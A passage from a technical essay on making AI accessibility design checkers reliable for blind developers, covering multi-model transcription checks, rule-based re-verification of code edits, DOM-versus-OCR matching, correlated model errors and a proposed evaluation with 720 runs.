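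All nine pictures were ambiguous or hard to interpret, so the trial can't show whether people would also lose trust in correct descriptions. Chen and colleagues also do not report how many errors participants missed. When participants had several answers, about 95% of their flags were based on an inconsistency, so they would probably have missed a mistake common to all nine descriptions. One participant also doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

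A tool can also compare answers without involving the user. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had several VLMs transcribe the same image and measured how much the transcripts differed. If they differed too much, a stronger model read the image again. On 1,000 pages that people had graded, this comparison sorted transcripts by quality with an F1 score of 48 to 51, while a model asked to judge the transcript scored 36 to 40. With two of the three models, the judge was better at recognising nearly perfect pages, so the comparison may raise more false alarms on good text.

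The threshold largely determines the cost. In one test, sending 15% of the images to GPT-4o raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and sending 91% raised it by 8.8. In another, most of the gain came from combining the first transcripts, which raised the score from the best single model's 888 out of 1,000 to 902. Sending 7.3% of the images to the stronger model then raised it to 907.

### Checking the page again after an edit

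To check an edit, a tool applies it to a copy of the page and renders the copy in the browser. It then reads the computed colours and recalculates the contrast of every text element, including those the edit did not target. If the contrast of any element has fallen, the tool rejects the edit. This rule would have rejected the edit of a participant in Huh and Pavel's study who put a white background behind white header text.

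Fernández-Navarro and Chicano (2026), in *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation*, tested a broader version. Their system finds faults with axe-core, a rule-based accessibility checker, has an LLM rewrite the code and runs axe-core again. It discards any edit that leaves the fault in place or adds a new one. On 12 public websites it removed an average of 80% of the faults, in just under 16 minutes per site. It fixed every fault on eight of those websites and less than half on each of the other four. On six projects built with the Angular framework, it removed 86%.

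Fernández-Navarro and Chicano do not report the number of discarded edits, so it is unclear how many harmful edits the second scan stopped. They also used Axe-core both to find faults and to evaluate the results, so the count excludes faults outside its rules. When the researchers compared the pages by eye, they found that new labels had slightly stretched the layout on two websites.

Scanning a file again after a repair seems to help more with rejecting bad edits than with producing good ones. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) compared a single attempt with a loop that validated each repair and tried again. The single attempt removed an average of 2.44 violations per file and the loop 2.42. Retries rarely helped, and fewer than 26% of the files ended up free of violations.

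### Matching the screenshot with the DOM

A tool that has both a screenshot and the DOM can match each visible text element with a line from OCR. Text that appears only in the DOM is hidden, or too faint or small for OCR to read. Text that appears only in the OCR output may come from an image, or a model may have invented it. Where the wording differs, the DOM is usually right. *ScreenParse* (2026) uses DOM text first and runs OCR only on elements whose DOM text is empty or unreliable, such as drawings made by a script.

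DOM text is unreliable on some websites, which store meaningless characters and use a custom font to display them as digits. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that reads a value from the screenshot and then verifies it against nearby DOM text. The agent replaces each such character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. On one website only 3.5% of a line was affected, but the affected part was the value the agent needed. A design checker that always trusted the DOM would replace a correct reading of that value with meaningless characters.

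Developers can also test visibility without OCR. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) hides one element at a time and checks whether the screenshot changes. Of 10,571 elements on 240 app screens, 10 made no difference when hidden and 79 made only a faint one. All 79 were low-contrast text. For a design checker, these would be real problems to report, and at roughly one for every three screens, there are few enough for a developer to read.

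A tool can't check words inside images against the DOM, so it would need a second OCR engine. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared two engines on 400,000 scanned pages. On about 21,300 of them, one engine returned text and the other returned nothing. Many of these pages were file folders. Without a correct transcript, a tool can't tell which engine was right, but the disagreement is a reason to report the page as uncertain.

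### Reporting gaps, sources and doubt

A coverage report states how much of a page each check reached. For example, it might say, "Line length checked for 38 of 40 text elements. Not checked: the caption under the second photo and the footer note." Naming the unchecked elements matters because they are probably the ones that most need attention. The total of 40 has to come from the DOM. If the tool counted only the elements OCR had found, it would report 38 out of 38 and leave out the two that OCR missed.

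For code, the tool can likewise count the CSS rules that affect the page and compare that number with the number it sent. It should also compare its own token count with the provider's, since a mismatch between the two was the only sign of the suspected cut in GPT-5.2's input.

Each result also needs a note of its source. "Text colour #595959, from the browser" deserves more trust than "a calm dark grey, from a language model". A confidence value needs a note of what it applies to, such as the words that OCR found. Xia and colleagues point out that people who review the output later cannot restore a signal of doubt that was lost between two components. They base this on a survey of the research, not on a trial.

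With this information, a tool can abstain by returning "not checked" instead of pass or fail. Missing evidence is a good trigger for abstaining because an ordinary program can detect when no OCR line matches the paragraph or no colour value reached the contrast check.

Agreement between repeated runs is a weaker trigger. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. If a tool accepted a science answer only when at least 80% of 50 runs agreed, GPT-4.1 would answer 77% of the questions and get 48% of those wrong, hardly better than its 52% error rate on all of them. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would lower the error rate from 42% to 28% but leave 41% of the questions unanswered. A threshold that works for one model may therefore do almost nothing for another. The rates themselves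 don't carry over to web pages, because the models are from 2025 and the questions were very difficult.

### Approval and the burden of warnings

A tool that writes the code itself, unlike DesignChecker, can require approval first and read out the old and new values and the elements they affect: "Notes: text from #999999 to #595959, contrast from 2.85 to 7.0, nothing else changed." A blind developer can judge from this whether the edit stays within its purpose, but not whether the new grey suits the page.

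Human reviewers miss some errors even when they can see the evidence. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 200 people for each of four face-recognition algorithms reviewed pairs of faces that the algorithm had matched. How well they caught false matches depended on the algorithm and its security setting. No trial seems to have measured how many bad edits blind developers stop when a tool asks for their approval.

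More warnings also take more time, and users may start to skip them, especially if few are accurate, as with the extension that van de Hoef and colleagues tested. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of errors in US food-assistance payments. When AI flags supplemented ordinary review, 27 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, and 24 did if reviewers corrected only 60%. Lowering the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% reduced the number only from 27 to 25, because unflagged cases could still receive an ordinary review, while flagged ones could not. The correction and detection rates are assumptions, but the mechanism also applies to web pages, so a flagged fault needs another check after the developer has tried to fix it.

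The trial by Chen and colleagues can't show whether people would ignore extra warnings, because participants were asked to look for unreliable claims and did so in a single session. Someone who hears the same kind of warning every time she saves a file may behave differently.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model can expose only the mistakes that it does not share with the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

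p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both. If the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% pass both. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, about 2.1% pass both. The weaker checker then rejects 57% of the false claims that the better one accepts, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

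Pairing models from different companies or families helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

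Larger groups have the same weakness. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) calculated that 17 VLMs had the voting power of about three independent ones. The best model was right but outvoted on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

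Multiple-choice questions make such coincidences more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers. A transcript can go wrong in far more ways, which is why differences between transcripts worked fairly well as a warning for Zhang and colleagues. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. No vote could have produced the right answer to those problems, but the models' wrong answers may have differed, and that disagreement could have revealed a problem.

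The danger arises when models fall back on the same expectation. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the relevant part of the image. Tools that all correct the same misprint, as in the DAISY Consortium's test, could likewise fail to flag the change in each other's text.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tool asks each model about a statement and its opposite in separate requests. For two panels of different lightness, these could be "the first panel is lighter than the second" and "the first panel is darker than the second". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their experiments, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It missed the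 rest because both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

### What a fixed rule can check

A contrast formula calculates a ratio from colour values alone, so a language model's expectations don't affect it. If a model labels pale text as readable, the formula still returns a low ratio of 1.8:1. The two can fail together only if they receive the same faulty input, such as a stylesheet missing its last rules. Reading the colours from the browser removes this shared source of error.

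Rules cover only what someone has expressed as a calculation. For example, the checker in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) measures contrast, text size, line spacing, the size of touch targets and whether content overflows a narrow screen, among other things. The repair loop accepts an edit only if none of these measurements gets worse. The researchers tested the loop with good and bad edits they had prepared, not edits from a language model, so the test supports the acceptance rule but doesn't show how often a model's edits would pass.

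A page can satisfy every rule and still have a confusing layout or clashing colours. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that its own contrast repairs meet the W3C threshold but may still leave people with colour-vision deficiencies unable to understand information that depends on colour. A tool needs a model or a person to catch such problems, but *AccessGuru*'s LLM-based detector, which looked for faults beyond the rules, sometimes invented violations.

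### A worked evaluation

A test of a tool like DesignChecker could start with 12 web pages built for it. Nine would have known design faults, including a paragraph with 110-character lines, and three would have none, so that testers can count false alarms. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* uses a similar mix of 30 faulty and 12 clean pages. Each page in the proposed test would have an easy and a hard version for each of three properties.

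| Property | Easy | Hard | Correct report on the hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the paragraph | #595959 on white | A grey too pale for the OCR engine | A contrast warning, plus any warning about line length |
| Colour of two panels | Red and blue | rgb(168, 180, 255) and rgb(194, 206, 255) | Two fitting names, or one name and the difference |
| Length of the code | Within the tool's limit | 20% over the limit | The same as for the short code |

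Testers can choose the pale grey by first running OCR alone on the six greys that Ide and colleagues used, which takes 72 readings for 12 pages. Several sighted people should agree beforehand on which colour names are acceptable. Testers can lengthen the code by adding CSS rules that apply to no element, keeping the rule for the paragraph's colour at the end. The page looks the same, but a tool that cuts off the end of the code loses that colour.

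Testers also have to confirm that each change adds only the intended fault. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model compare the code and screenshots from before and after the change. The paper also forbids code comments that would reveal the fault, such as "low contrast".

| Condition | Versions | Runs (12 pages, 5 repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties easy | 1 | 60 |
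| One property hard | 3 | 180 |
| Two properties hard | 3 | 180 |
| All three hard | 1 | 60 |
| All three hard, with correct text lines supplied | 1 | 60 |
| All three hard, with correct colour names supplied | 1 | 60 |
| All three hard, with complete computed styles supplied | 1 | 60 |
| All three hard, with all three corrections | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 720 |

Rahman's experiment also had 720 model calls and cost about $2.27. This one would cost more, because a run can involve several calls and many of the pages are long.

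For each run, testers record the share of known issues missing from the report and the share of warnings that match no known issue. They also apply each suggested edit to a copy of the page. An edit counts as harmful if it worsens the result of a rule-based check or if a sighted designer, who does not know which version is the original, finds a new fault.

Comparing the conditions shows how many extra errors occur when faults combine. Suppose the tool misses 5% of issues on easy pages, 15% with faint text, 20% with long code and 45% with both (invented figures). Adding the separate increases of 10 and 15 points to the 5% starting rate gives 30%, so the other 15 points would come from the combination. The runs with supplied corrections then show which correction prevents the most missed issues.

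Repeated runs of the same page are not independent, so the analysis should compare versions of the same page and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pages, much as Rahman did with his cases. Twelve pages are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. A fault that appeared on none of them could still affect up to 22% of similar pages, by the same calculation as for the users who mentioned no errors. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 pages and 3,540 runs.

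Testers can run most of the safeguards on the saved outputs. Without new model calls, they can match OCR lines with the DOM, recalculate contrast, produce coverage reports and compare the answers from the five repeats. Only checking against a second model requires new runs. For each safeguard, testers count the errors it flags, the correct results it wrongly flags and the time it adds.

The last measure requires users. Sixteen blind or low-vision developers could each work with six saved reports, three with safeguards and three without. In each set of three, two reports would contain two known errors each and the third would contain none. This gives 64 errors with safeguards and 64 without, a known total that DesignChecker's study lacked. Participants would edit the pages as they normally do. The researchers would wait until afterwards to ask which statements they doubted and tell them what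 was wrong. They would then calculate the share of errors noticed and count the correct statements doubted and the wrong suggestions followed. A second session after several weeks of daily use would show whether the developers still listen to the warnings.
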